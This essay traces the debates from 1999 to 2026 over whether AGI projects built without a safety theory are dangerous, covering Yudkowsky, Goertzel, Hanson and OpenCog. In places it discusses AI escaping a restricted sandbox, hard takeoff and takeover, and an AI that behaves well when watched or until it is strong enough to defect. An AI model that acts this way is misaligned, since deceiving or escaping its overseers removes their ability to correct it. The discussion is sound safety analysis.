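Yudkowsky asked cousin_it not to go ahead. He wrote that EURISKO's approach led to AGI but not to Friendly AI, and that he was glad the code was unpublished. Ten years earlier, he had wanted the code himself. In a December 1999 message, he said he had emailed Lenat and had no response, and he asked another subscriber for the address of a friend who might have a copy. He was planning his own seed AI at the time, before his change of mind in late 2002.

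Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether he really believed that so little separated an impressive program from a catastrophic one. He answered that he did not know the space of self-modifying programs very well, so he saw a noticeable probability of disaster in anything even slightly beyond what people had already tried. If people kept making small improvements, one of them would eventually be the last, and he could not say how many would come before it.

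Thom Blake took this as a general rule that nobody should work on AGI before working out Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that his objection was more specific. Friendly AI needs precise self-modification, which needs a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He thought such a theory would resemble present-day probability theory and decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty), but would be more powerful and general. EURISKO modified itself ad hoc, using whatever worked. He wrote that this path, taken far enough, leads to "shattered planets". He thought EURISKO itself was only a first step along it.

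Precision matters because small errors add up over many rewrites, as Goertzel had pointed out in 2002. Even a one-in-a-million chance of damage per rewrite would probably spoil a program's goals within a few million rewrites.

Testing cannot easily show that a program's method of rewriting itself is reliable enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a million, a builder would need about three million trials without an error, and each trial would have to reveal damage that might not affect behaviour until later. A proof can cover every case. If a program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one, a programmer can sometimes prove that the two routines always give the same output. Replacements proved equivalent in this way do no damage, however many the program makes.

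Such proofs only work for things that somebody has defined exactly. A participant called rwallace, who was working on them, thought they could make software engineering much more productive. His example was an index, which a program could safely replace with any faster version it could prove met the same specification. But nobody knew how to write a specification for an "intuitive" user interface, because it would have to describe human psychology. A proof that an AI keeps its goals has a similar limit, because it can't show that the goals were the right ones to begin with.

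The programs that Yudkowsky feared do not need such proofs. An ad hoc system can keep any change that raises its test scores and become more capable while its goals drift. A machine that makes paperclips is no less dangerous if its successors' goal shifts to a slightly different paperclip. Requiring precision therefore slows only the builders who accept it, which is why Yudkowsky cared what hobbyists chose to do.

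### Whether tinkering was dangerous, or necessary

The most direct reply was that AI was nowhere near dangerous. One reader cited a 2005 paper from a leading conference, co-written by Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Its long and complicated algorithm controlled a monkey in a simulated playroom five squares wide, with a light switch and a bell. The reader doubted that such a program would soon escape and take over the world.

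This was a fair description of much research at the time, but another participant pointed out that ability can rise suddenly. Humans have had a very different effect on the world from other great apes, despite having very similar brains. A third participant thought the distance to AGI hardly mattered, because nobody knew how long Friendly AI would take either. On this view, any progress towards AGI without matching progress on safety made the position worse, even if AGI was a hundred years away. That conclusion depends on AGI work not also helping people learn how to make AGI safe, which was the next point in dispute.

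One reader mocked ad hoc AI by comparing it to building an aircraft by trial and error, where the builder has added wings and made them flap, and now wonders whether it needs feathers. Another replied that people had developed aircraft in much this way before anyone could design them from theory alone. Asciilifeform compared Friendly AI research to inventing the ground fault interrupter, a safety switch, before the discovery of electricity. Others thought even a limited EURISKO would be worth having as a second example of how intelligence can work, since animal brains were the only one available.

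The aircraft example supports tinkering as a way to learn, but when a bad wing killed an early experimenter, other people could study the wreck and build a better one. If the first serious failure of an AGI kills everybody, nobody will be left to try again. The comparison therefore holds only for programs too weak to do serious harm, and nobody in the thread could say where that limit was.

One participant who had once favoured studying ad hoc systems had given up on them for a different reason. After learning more rigorous methods, he found that they had very little overlap with ad hoc work. His intuitions from ad hoc systems remained only as "naive clumsy caricatures". He still gave such projects a small but decent chance of producing a powerful AI in the near future, though he no longer expected that AI to be good for people, or even useful as a prototype for one that was.

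Another contributor, looking for a safe way to experiment, suggested restricting a self-improving program to mathematics. People would give it a theorem, receive a proof or a refutation, and then erase its memory. If it became superhuman, it might help to develop Friendly AI. Critics replied that it might escape through a flaw in its software, and that other people would adapt its methods to unrestricted tasks. He thought a formally verified virtual machine would guard against escape. He answered that the second objection would also rule out working on any kind of AI, or even talking about it.

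### Secrecy

When a reader said that Yudkowsky's warning only made the project more attractive, Yudkowsky replied that this was why he did not discuss dangerous paths until someone he could influence proposed to take one. He expected "plenty of idiots" to treat such a discussion as an instruction manual.

A critic called this secrecy "security by obscurity", the computer engineers' term for protecting a system by hiding how it works instead of fixing its faults. He thought secrecy raised the chance that a rogue would outwit the mainstream, so well-meaning researchers should know everything the others knew. They could then answer a dangerous AGI with one of their own. He admitted that he had not studied the question for years and that his dismissal might be too quick. His remedy works if the second AGI arrives in time. It would not in a hard takeoff, and in a soft takeoff the danger that secrecy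 is meant to prevent is smaller anyway.

Little was left to keep secret. Richard Kennaway, a reader with access to a university library, found Lenat's detailed papers and put them online. Another reader found a thesis by Ken Haase, who claimed to have improved on EURISKO, and asked whether posting the link would be irresponsible, though he added that it was not hard to find. Cousin_it spent half an hour with Lenat's papers and still could not tell what EURISKO's main loop did. The vague published descriptions had held him up more than Yudkowsky's warning, and he told anyone who was worried that they could relax for the moment.

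### The danger of stopping

Rwallace thought the warnings were dangerous. He argued that civilisations do not last for ever, and that this one was confined to a single planet with dwindling resources, where everyone was within range of everyone else's weapons. Escaping this situation would require better technology, which would require software that helps people manage complexity. If the best programmers came to fear anything more ambitious than a social networking site, humanity might miss its chance. He thought the outcome might be decided by 2100, because the easily reached fossil fuels that had powered the first industrial revolution would not be available for a second.

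*Why safety is not safe*, a LessWrong post of June 2009, expresses the same fear through a story. In 3009, a librarian travels by horse and cart through a world where oil ran out long ago and the moon landings are a legend.

Rhollerith, another participant, objected that better science can reduce complexity as well as add to it. He gave the example of Newton, whose correct theory of motion let people throw away most earlier books on the subject. He also argued that the dangers rwallace raised were slow, some of them on a geological timescale, whereas AI might destroy civilisation within 30 to 100 years. He thought it unwise to increase a fast danger to reduce a slow one.

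A further critic separated the argument into six claims, and put a deliberately generous probability on each.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity. | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible. | 0.9 |
| Human-level AGI in the near future is neither possible nor dangerous. | 0.9 |
| Someone working on AGI is crucial to those breakthroughs. | 0.1 |
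| Fear of unfriendly AI puts that person off. | 0.01 |
| The period in which science can succeed is short. | 0.05 |

The product of these six probabilities is about one in 50,000, which is below the one in 10,000 that a participant elsewhere in the thread had suggested as the level at which somebody ought to look into a risk. But the result depends almost entirely on the last three numbers, for which the critic gave only brief reasons. If each of them were 0.5, the product would be about one in 20. The smallest of the six, the chance that fear puts off the crucial person, is at least consistent with the thread, where the warning made one reader keener.

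Asciilifeform agreed with rwallace about stagnation. He expected the end of cheap oil to ruin humanity, and would accept being turned into paperclips as an honourable death, better than dying of old age or in a war over resources. A reader said this reminded him of an acquaintance who defended reckless driving by saying that life is about taking risks, but added that the driver was mostly risking his own life. Asciilifeform replied that advocates of fast AGI would accept the blame for a paperclip disaster when advocates of Friendliness accepted the blame for an asteroid strike that an AGI could have prevented. He was right that delay also has consequences, but he did not explain why one programmer should make that choice for several billion people.

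### Advice for a friend

In January 2010 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong asked on LessWrong for safety advice to pass on to a friend who was about to start programming an AI. In his post, *Advice for AI makers*, he assumed that the friend would go ahead. If Yudkowsky was right in what he had told Hibbard about guidelines in 2003, there was little to offer a beginner except the theory itself and the advice to wait.

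Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that AGI is hard, which was why "would-be meddling dabblers" had not killed anyone. This counters the view that the long record of harmless failures suggests such projects are safe. Suppose that a thousand hobbyists have tried to build an AGI and all have failed. Each one's chance of success is then probably below about 0.3 per cent, because at that rate a thousand failures in a row would happen only one time in twenty. But these failures are not evidence about what an AGI would do if someone succeeded in building one.

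Even the first inference is open to doubt. In the EURISKO thread, one reader had joked that in worlds where AI did not stagnate, nobody was left to read the discussion. If success would have killed every observer, anyone still alive will see only past failures, however likely success had been. Another reader objected that, by this reasoning, nobody would need to worry about any fatal risk.

Some readers then asked about Goertzel. SIAI had been publicly warning about people who built AGI without a theory of Friendliness, yet it had made one of them its director of research. Yudkowsky had written in 2005 that everyone would die if Goertzel's Novamente succeeded. The explanation was that each side considered the other "mostly harmless".

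That answer is consistent with the 2005 prediction, which was conditional on success, because Yudkowsky did not expect Novamente to succeed. But it is awkward. Goertzel had a company, a team of programmers and more than ten years of work on his design. If he was mostly harmless, Armstrong's friend was even more so, and it is hard to see why either needed to stop.

Yudkowsky could reply that even a very small chance of killing everyone is too large. If a project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing nearly seven billion people, its expected death toll is about 7,000. By that reasoning, SIAI should have tried to end Goertzel's project, but it gave him a title that could only have helped his standing. The appointment suggests that people at the institute did not fully apply the argument to a colleague whom they knew and thought unlikely to succeed.

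Yudkowsky thought builders carried on because some risks felt more real to them than others. In his 2008 essay on his earlier mistakes, he said that AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival's success in the headlines, and that those with companies could imagine running out of money, but he doubted that killing six billion people by mistake was as real to them. In the EURISKO thread, another writer suggested that builders were motivated by hope, because ad hoc work might lead to a sudden, thrilling discovery, whereas formal theory advances in small steps.

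### Who was good enough

Yudkowsky did not think that many people could develop the theory that a safe AI project required. In about 2002 he had written, on a page called *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough to build a Friendly AI. Others could give money, or compete for a few places for programmers who were not geniuses. He added that the project would probably use Java, an ordinary commercial programming language. One reader compared this to announcing a time machine and saying that the parts would come from a department store.

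The page discouraged people. One reader remembered it as saying that anyone with an IQ below 9,000 should do nothing but send SIAI money, though he later admitted that the figure was his own. When SIAI invited applications some years afterwards, it acknowledged that more than one brilliant and capable person had not contacted it for fear of not being good enough. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the standard for the final programming team, not for everyone at the institute, and that the page needed updating. He had also come to think that the choice of programming language hardly mattered, because "AI is not a coding problem".

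In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls failing to persuade a pleasant, eager man that he had no hope of working on Friendly AI. The man replied that if a master's degree in chemistry was not enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anyone to help him. Yudkowsky answers that people struggle to distinguish between levels of ability above their own. He suggests that even the best physicist in ancient Greece might have been unable to imagine a Newton. He also argues that the people then working on AGI were a poor guide to how well their successors would understand Friendliness, since a breakthrough might attract much abler scientists.

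A commenter found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's other writings. Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, yet he was now treating the differences among scientists as decisive. The commenter also pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. The second point is correct, but Yudkowsky could accept it, because evolution did not produce minds that pursue what it selected for. People use contraception, for instance. He claimed that making a mind safe takes far more ability than making one, which would explain why an incompetent builder might be dangerous.

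Critics retorted that Yudkowsky himself had no degree and no working system. The missing degree is the weaker objection, since his charge had never depended on degrees. The missing system matters more, because a builder's program can fail in public, as Webmind's did, and outsiders learn something from the failure. Yudkowsky had only a theory, which was largely unpublished and, by his own account, unfinished. He could say that he met his own rule, because he was not building anything. But if people cannot distinguish levels of competence above their own, a hobbyist he advised to stop had no good way to judge whether he understood the problem better. Yudkowsky also had no good way to recognise a hobbyist who understood it better than he did.

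## Goertzel's answer to the "Scary Idea", 2010 to 2025

Goertzel received the same advice as the hobbyists. In 2010 he described his latest AGI project, OpenCog, on his blog, and many readers influenced by SIAI warned in the comments that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. Some hoped he would fail, and one compared continuing the project to committing the Holocaust. He answered that October in his essay on SIAI's "Scary Idea", which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

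OpenCog was the kind of project SIAI warned against, but SIAI had helped to start it. By Goertzel's account, SIAI and his company Novamente jointly provided its first funding in 2008. The project began with software from Novamente and was open source, so anyone could read, copy and change the code. Goertzel became SIAI's director of research at that time, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened when SIAI changed leaders, and he gave up the title after the institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus.

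### The premises and the replies

The Scary Idea, as Goertzel stated it, is that progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI might kill everyone, and thought the same of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He objected to the step from "might" to "very probably". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that step, so he assembled one from what SIAI's supporters said:

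1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may rapidly come to have little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

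Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might give a mind a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing others. He was much more doubtful about the other premises.

Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will go on changing alongside AGI. A LessWrong reader did not want to fix today's values permanently, but was at least as troubled that they might drift in a random direction. This reader wanted values to change according to deeper standards that people share. Another reader asked whether people share any such standards. Goertzel's evidence comes entirely from human minds, which share a biology, as he had acknowledged in 2002.

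Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual, which would give people some warning. In a later discussion, a reader who defended the Scary Idea admitted that the hard takeoff was its only really speculative step. This reader thought that an AI that understood its own design would make its goals permanent, and that if those goals left out anything people value, the AI's enormous power would make the results horrible. Another reader replied that the later steps also lacked impressive technical arguments, largely because nobody had ever built an AGI.

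A gradual approach helps only if people act before the AGI reaches the dangerous level. If a hard takeoff becomes possible at human level, the first machine shown beyond doubt to have human-level intelligence is already dangerous.

Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff without a proof was to end badly. He thought the odds depended on features of the AGI that researchers would identify over the coming decades by experimenting with early systems. A LessWrong reader answered that expecting a superintelligence to pursue human values means favouring one possibility out of a vast number without evidence, and that the Scary Idea is only that something else will probably happen. Someone else pointed out that this is not quite the Scary Idea, because a machine could fail to pursue human values without ending the human race. SIAI therefore also needed its argument that a superintelligence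 would want the matter and energy people use, or would remove people as a threat.

For extinction to be probable, both premises of the Scary Idea must be likely. If a hard takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a 60 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. To make it 90 per cent, both figures would have to be about 95 per cent. Goertzel could therefore reject the Scary Idea with only moderate doubts about its premises. But a 30 per cent risk of extinction would still be a very good reason not to go ahead, so he also needed to show that stopping was worse. He argued that AGI could cure diseases, greatly extend life and protect people from other dangerous technologies. If other people avoided building it because of speculative worries, he wrote, "then you're killing my grandma". He gave no estimates that would let a reader compare the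 danger of building AGI with the danger of stopping.

Some LessWrong readers shared Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument. *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a post there discussing his essay, quoted his remark that anyone who wanted a clear case for the Scary Idea had to construct it. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, written in reply to the essay, asked the institute to state its chain of reasoning and the probabilities it had used. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's side had already dealt with every point several times, and was told that the answers were buried under hundreds of posts. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, partly conceded a similar complaint from Karnofsky. In a comment quoted in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that some of the criticisms were wrong but that SIAI had not answered them "in clear argumentative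 writing".

### Random minds and taught minds

Muehlhauser and Goertzel exchanged long messages between January and May 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with their points of agreement, including that AGI is likely this century and that people are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They disagreed mainly about what kind of mind a builder would produce.

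Goertzel called the argument about random minds irrelevant, because "nobody is advocating building a random mind". In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he said he wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like structure and a goal system that looked Friendly. It would follow its goals more rationally than people do. Its makers would then raise it with care and make it part of society.

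Goertzel was right about the argument as he had stated it. The number of possible hostile minds matters little if builders are unlikely to choose them. Similarly, nearly every random string of a thousand characters is gibberish, but that is no reason to expect gibberish in a letter that somebody has written.

Goertzel's reply shows that a builder does far better than a random draw, but not how accurately a builder can choose a mind's features. Suppose a tolerable mind must have a thousand yes-or-no features set correctly. A random mind has practically no chance of that. If a builder's design and teaching set 990 of them correctly but leave the other ten to chance, the project succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. If they leave just one to chance, it succeeds half the time. Yudkowsky thought that a builder without a theory was bound to get some of the features wrong.

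One LessWrong reader argued that Goertzel's position was closer to SIAI's than he thought. If Goertzel believed his AI would arrive at exactly the right goals before a hard takeoff fixed them, the reader reasoned, he was working on Friendly AI, and the two sides disagreed only about whether his method would succeed. Another reader, who wanted the dispute settled in writing, asked for an argument that an AGI would probably be unfriendly if its makers intended it to be Friendly but had not proved that it was. That was the case Goertzel cared about, and the random-mind argument does not cover it.

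Goertzel still compares teaching an AGI to raising children. Shapira challenged the comparison in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), a debate on his AI-risk podcast. Goertzel, who has five children, said that worrying about random minds was like arguing that "a random kid won't love me". Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and that a loving upbringing brings it out, so an AGI's makers must design a similar capacity into it. That makes his position more plausible, but it also means that good teaching is not enough. The makers must also know what to build in, and nobody has ever raised a non-human mind to adult human ability.

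Goertzel also doubted that a very intelligent machine could keep a very silly goal. In 2012 he gave the example of a machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called the goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser said he did not know what this meant. The goal is stupid by human standards, but the machine has no reason to adopt those standards, since doing so would result in fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

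Goertzel then gave a more definite reason. Working out every action from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real system would do much of its thinking through processes that need less computation and that its goals do not fully control. As the system dealt with the world, those processes could shift it from some goals to others. He intuitively expected it to abandon the Mickey Mouse goal. He had no rigorous argument for this, but said that SIAI had none to show that such a machine was possible either.

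If this kind of drift happens, it threatens good goals as well as silly ones. Goertzel had objected in 2002 that an AI told to maximise Friendliness would gradually lose its grasp of what the word meant. The drift would be reassuring only if it favoured kindness, which needs a separate argument. Later in the exchange he proposed that intelligence and goals are strongly linked in practice, even if any combination is possible in principle. For example, he doubted that a superintelligence would keep pursuing a task as simple as calculating the digits of pi, though a reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on it.

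One participant attributed the whole dispute to different pictures of an AGI. People on LessWrong tended to imagine a program that carries out whatever goal it has, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person, who can grow up and reconsider. Each picture fits some systems that someone might build, and in 2012 neither side had an actual AGI as an example.

### Better odds without a proof

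Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI safe. A proof would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of safety, which nobody had. He also suspected that any general intelligence that could run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

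He wanted researchers to build modest systems first, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and assistants for scientists, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Once they had a sound theory, humanity could decide whether to build a superhuman AI or pause. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) developed this into a list of measures, with examples from OpenCog, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They offered no guarantees, but aimed for AIs that would be "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They also cited the objection that Friendliness is a vague concept, from a list by Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, that answers fourteen objections to Friendly AI. That vagueness is a problem for anyone who wants a proof, but it has little bearing on whether an AI would turn out well if people taught it.

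Goertzel and Pitt favoured open development, though they called this an intuition they could not demonstrate. Outsiders can find faults in public code, and the two men distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. A secret project could also lose control of its work if someone subverted its leaders, seized it by force or persuaded a member to defect. Terrorists could copy an open project, but Goertzel and Pitt observed that terrorist groups made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in print, apparently because they lacked the skill to turn it into working systems. A capable AGI might supply that skill, which would make past experience a poor guide.

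They did not expect governments to stop AGI. After an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AGI is near, no country would want to fall behind. Before such a moment, officials would not know what to ban, because nobody could draw a clear line between AGI research and ordinary software such as search engines. Hibbard's 2003 draft law had avoided that problem by regulating learning machines above a certain computing speed.

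Two of the nine measures concern moral education. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to be able to learn ethics in all the ways people do, by recalling similar cases, sharing others' feelings, forming habits and reasoning from principles. Human players in a virtual world would teach it by praising or reproaching it and explaining why. They would introduce abstract ideas about justice only after it had learned to share. OpenCog was to start out wanting its teacher's approval, so good behaviour in front of the teacher would be very weak evidence that it had learned ethics, for the reason Yudkowsky had given in his argument about AIXI. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations would be better evidence, if the system had something to gain from behaving badly and believed that nobody would find out.

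Goertzel and Pitt did not model an AGI's goal system on that of humans, because people are often unethical and tend to abuse power. An AGI would instead have a few stable top goals and derive most of its other goals from them. OpenCog's characters at that time had the goals of getting energy, certainty and company, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had chosen these to promote Friendliness. A useful test of this approach would be whether a system still understood its top goals in the same way after rewriting itself many times.

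They also wanted self-improvement to start slowly. An AGI would have a built-in desire to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself, which is almost the opposite of the common proposal to seal it off from the world. Researchers could test this safeguard by giving the people it consults some harmful changes to review and counting how many they notice. Reviewers would probably notice fewer as the changes became harder to understand.

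Other measures would connect an AGI closely to the internet and use it to find out what people value. Goertzel and Pitt compared two ways of doing this, using the example of Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wishes to be non-violent. Yudkowsky's CEV would exclude the desire to kill because of the kind of person Bob wants to be. Goertzel's earlier proposal would exclude it because few people share it and it does not fit a compact, consistent account of human values. By 2012 he preferred a "blend" that people would produce themselves. Opponents would explore possible futures together in detail until each side agreed that the result contained enough of what mattered to it. This method had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. Success would be easy to recognise in a small group, because the members could say whether they accepted the result. Goertzel and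 Pitt admitted that internet discussion was then moving the other way, towards short messages between people who already agreed.

A community of AGIs with similar ethics might restrain any member that went wrong. Researchers could test such a community by adding a faulty member and seeing whether the others stopped it. The paper concedes that the community would fail to restrain a member that underwent a hard takeoff. AGIs built to the same design would also probably share its mistakes.

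Goertzel and Pitt wanted ethical theory to advance together with the software. As one way to gain time, they suggested an "AGI Nanny", an AGI with at least human intelligence and wide powers to watch and police humanity. It would prevent anyone from building a more advanced AGI too soon, then give up control once people understood the subject well enough. They asked how it could come to power ethically but did not answer, and whoever installed it would be the kind of self-appointed elite they distrusted.

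Their last measure was to develop AGI sooner. They argued that better computers and programming tools make it faster to turn the same ideas into working systems, so a project begun in 2012 would advance more slowly than one begun in 2022 and leave more time for ethics. But early work gives later builders ideas and code, and in an open project those builders may include people who don't care about ethics. Starting early reduces the danger only if it advances ethical understanding more than it helps those people.

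Goertzel and Pitt said the combined effect of their measures seemed "impossible to estimate quantitatively". Observing the final outcomes would not help much, even in principle. To detect reliably that a set of measures had raised the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent, someone would need to compare about 400 projects that used them with 400 that did not, and nobody could collect those results if one failure could end the human race. The evidence has to come from weaker systems, and it is useful only if stronger ones behave similarly.

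### Two books, 2014 and 2025

In the 2010 essay, Goertzel named Bostrom, Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. Some LessWrong readers questioned whether this was true of Bostrom, who had already published warnings about unfriendly superintelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) largely settled the question. In a long review with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) found nearly all of the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's writings and preferred Yudkowsky's version because it was plainer.

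Goertzel agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that machines could become far more intelligent than any human, and that the rise from human to superhuman level would probably take years rather than decades. He thought their arguments had "some logical foundation", but repeated his complaint that they discussed possible disasters as if they had shown them to be likely. He also made a new argument, that they treated every intelligent system as a maximiser of reward and so mistook a danger of one approach to building AI for a danger of AI in general.

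He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended" intelligence, in which an intelligent system organises itself and keeps outgrowing its earlier form as it interacts with a changing world, so no fixed measure of success sums up what it does. This may describe people better, but it offers limited reassurance about AI. It does not make a reward-maximising machine any safer if someone builds one, and a mind that keeps outgrowing its earlier form may outgrow its concern for humans too. Goertzel himself called the resulting future wide open and uncertain.

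Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review, appeared a week later. As quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, the book's warning applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. Yudkowsky had thus extended the charge of recklessness from small projects without a theory to include the largest AI companies.

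The book also gave critics a single text to answer, something Goertzel had wanted in 2010. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call it the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom but complain that it contains too little evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since their own critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world.

Goertzel replied within weeks in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025). Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, had recommended the reply on a mailing list by 1 October. Goertzel said it reached much the same conclusion as his 2010 essay. He again accepted that nobody can rule out human extinction but denied that this makes it likely. He wrote that builders create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and a purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than picking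 minds at random.

Goertzel's new evidence was that developers can influence the behaviour of language models through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He also argued that intelligence and kindness tend to go together in nature, since mammals are cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But caring for their young may explain mammals' compassion better than intelligence does, and AIs have no such history. Goertzel and Pitt's 2012 paper had also reported the opposite argument, that humanity's exploitation of less intelligent creatures is a bad sign for how a superintelligence would treat people.

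A reader corrected Goertzel's claim that the book treats beneficial AGI as impossible. The book's warning concerns current techniques, in which developers "grow" a neural network by training it instead of designing its workings by hand. Taken literally, the warning might not cover Hyperon, which Goertzel's team was then building and which he described as very different from a language model. Yudkowsky might still have considered Hyperon unsafe, given his 2005 verdict on Novamente.

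Yudkowsky's position had changed more than Goertzel's. Yudkowsky's institute had set out to build a Friendly AI, but he now warned against anyone building a superintelligence by the methods in use. Goertzel accused him of alternating for decades between believing that only he could build safe AGI and believing that anyone who built it would kill everyone. In the 2015 review, however, Goertzel had described a steadier change, in which Yudkowsky became increasingly impressed by how hard the problem was.

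Goertzel's forecast for the arrival of AGI barely changed. In 2015 he thought human-level AGI was one to two decades away, and in 2025 he expected it around 2029. His forecast of how soon machines would then become superhuman grew more definite. In 2015 he said only that it would take years, not decades, but by his 2026 debate with Shapira he expected machines to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human level. His 2010 plan depended on studying early systems before deciding what to do next. On the 2026 timetable, people would have at most a year to learn whatever they could learn only from a human-level machine. He also put more weight on decentralisation. He thought AGI would be less likely to serve one group's narrow aims if it ran on a worldwide network of computers with no single owner.

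Goertzel had tried to prove that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself. He told Shapira he had convinced himself that a well-designed system would do so if it was already superintelligent and kind, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He could not prove this for a machine at roughly human level, and he had not convinced himself that an AI that started out nasty would become kind. The first AGIs would therefore go through their most uncertain period without the proof that SIAI had demanded in 2010.

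By then his method of learning from weak systems was producing some results. His team was testing OmegaCLAW, a program that combines a language model with a separate memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes changed itself so badly that it stopped working, or misunderstood a request and did the wrong thing. The team responded by having it try each change on a copy of itself first. These failures came from incompetence and were easy to see, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's 2003 argument behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Goertzel expected to add a goal system that included compassion by the end of the summer of 2026, and to start testing it that autumn.

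## Small teams or large laboratories, 2008 to 2026

The charge against small projects assumes that one group's AI could get far ahead of everyone else's. Goertzel thought people would have some warning before that happened. Hanson doubted that it would happen at all, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks on Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprinted the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a hard takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of it as a "fast, local increase in capability", where "local" means that it happens in one place while the rest of the world stays much as it was.

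Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

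### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making tools. It uses each improved tool to improve the others, and plans to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart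 much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson listed "lumpiness" among some fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He called a design lumpy if its improvement comes from one great insight rather than many small ones. If one insight made a tool 21,000 times better, the team that found it could get far ahead of everyone else. Suppose instead that the same improvement took a thousand insights, each making the tool 1 per cent better (1.01 to the power of 1,000 is about 21,000). A secretive team that found fifty of them would improve its tool by only 64 per cent.

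Hanson gave most weight to leaks of information. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas farming and industry had much less one-sided results. He attributed the difference mainly to copying. Villagers could take up farming by watching their neighbours, and he expected future innovations to spread the same way.

Hanson also made a forecast from growth rates. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 900 years under farming, and that the industrial economy doubles every 15. If another transition multiplied growth by as much as the last two did, the world economy would double in a week to a month. He therefore expected change at least as dramatic as most believers in the singularity did, but across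 a whole economy. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### Brains that rewrite themselves

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a self-improving AI with Engelbart's mouse. In his view, Engelbart's team had improved its tools but not the brains that used them. If moving text around takes a tenth of an engineer's day, even a perfect editing tool makes the engineer only 11 per cent more productive. Improving the engineer's ability to think would affect the whole day's work.

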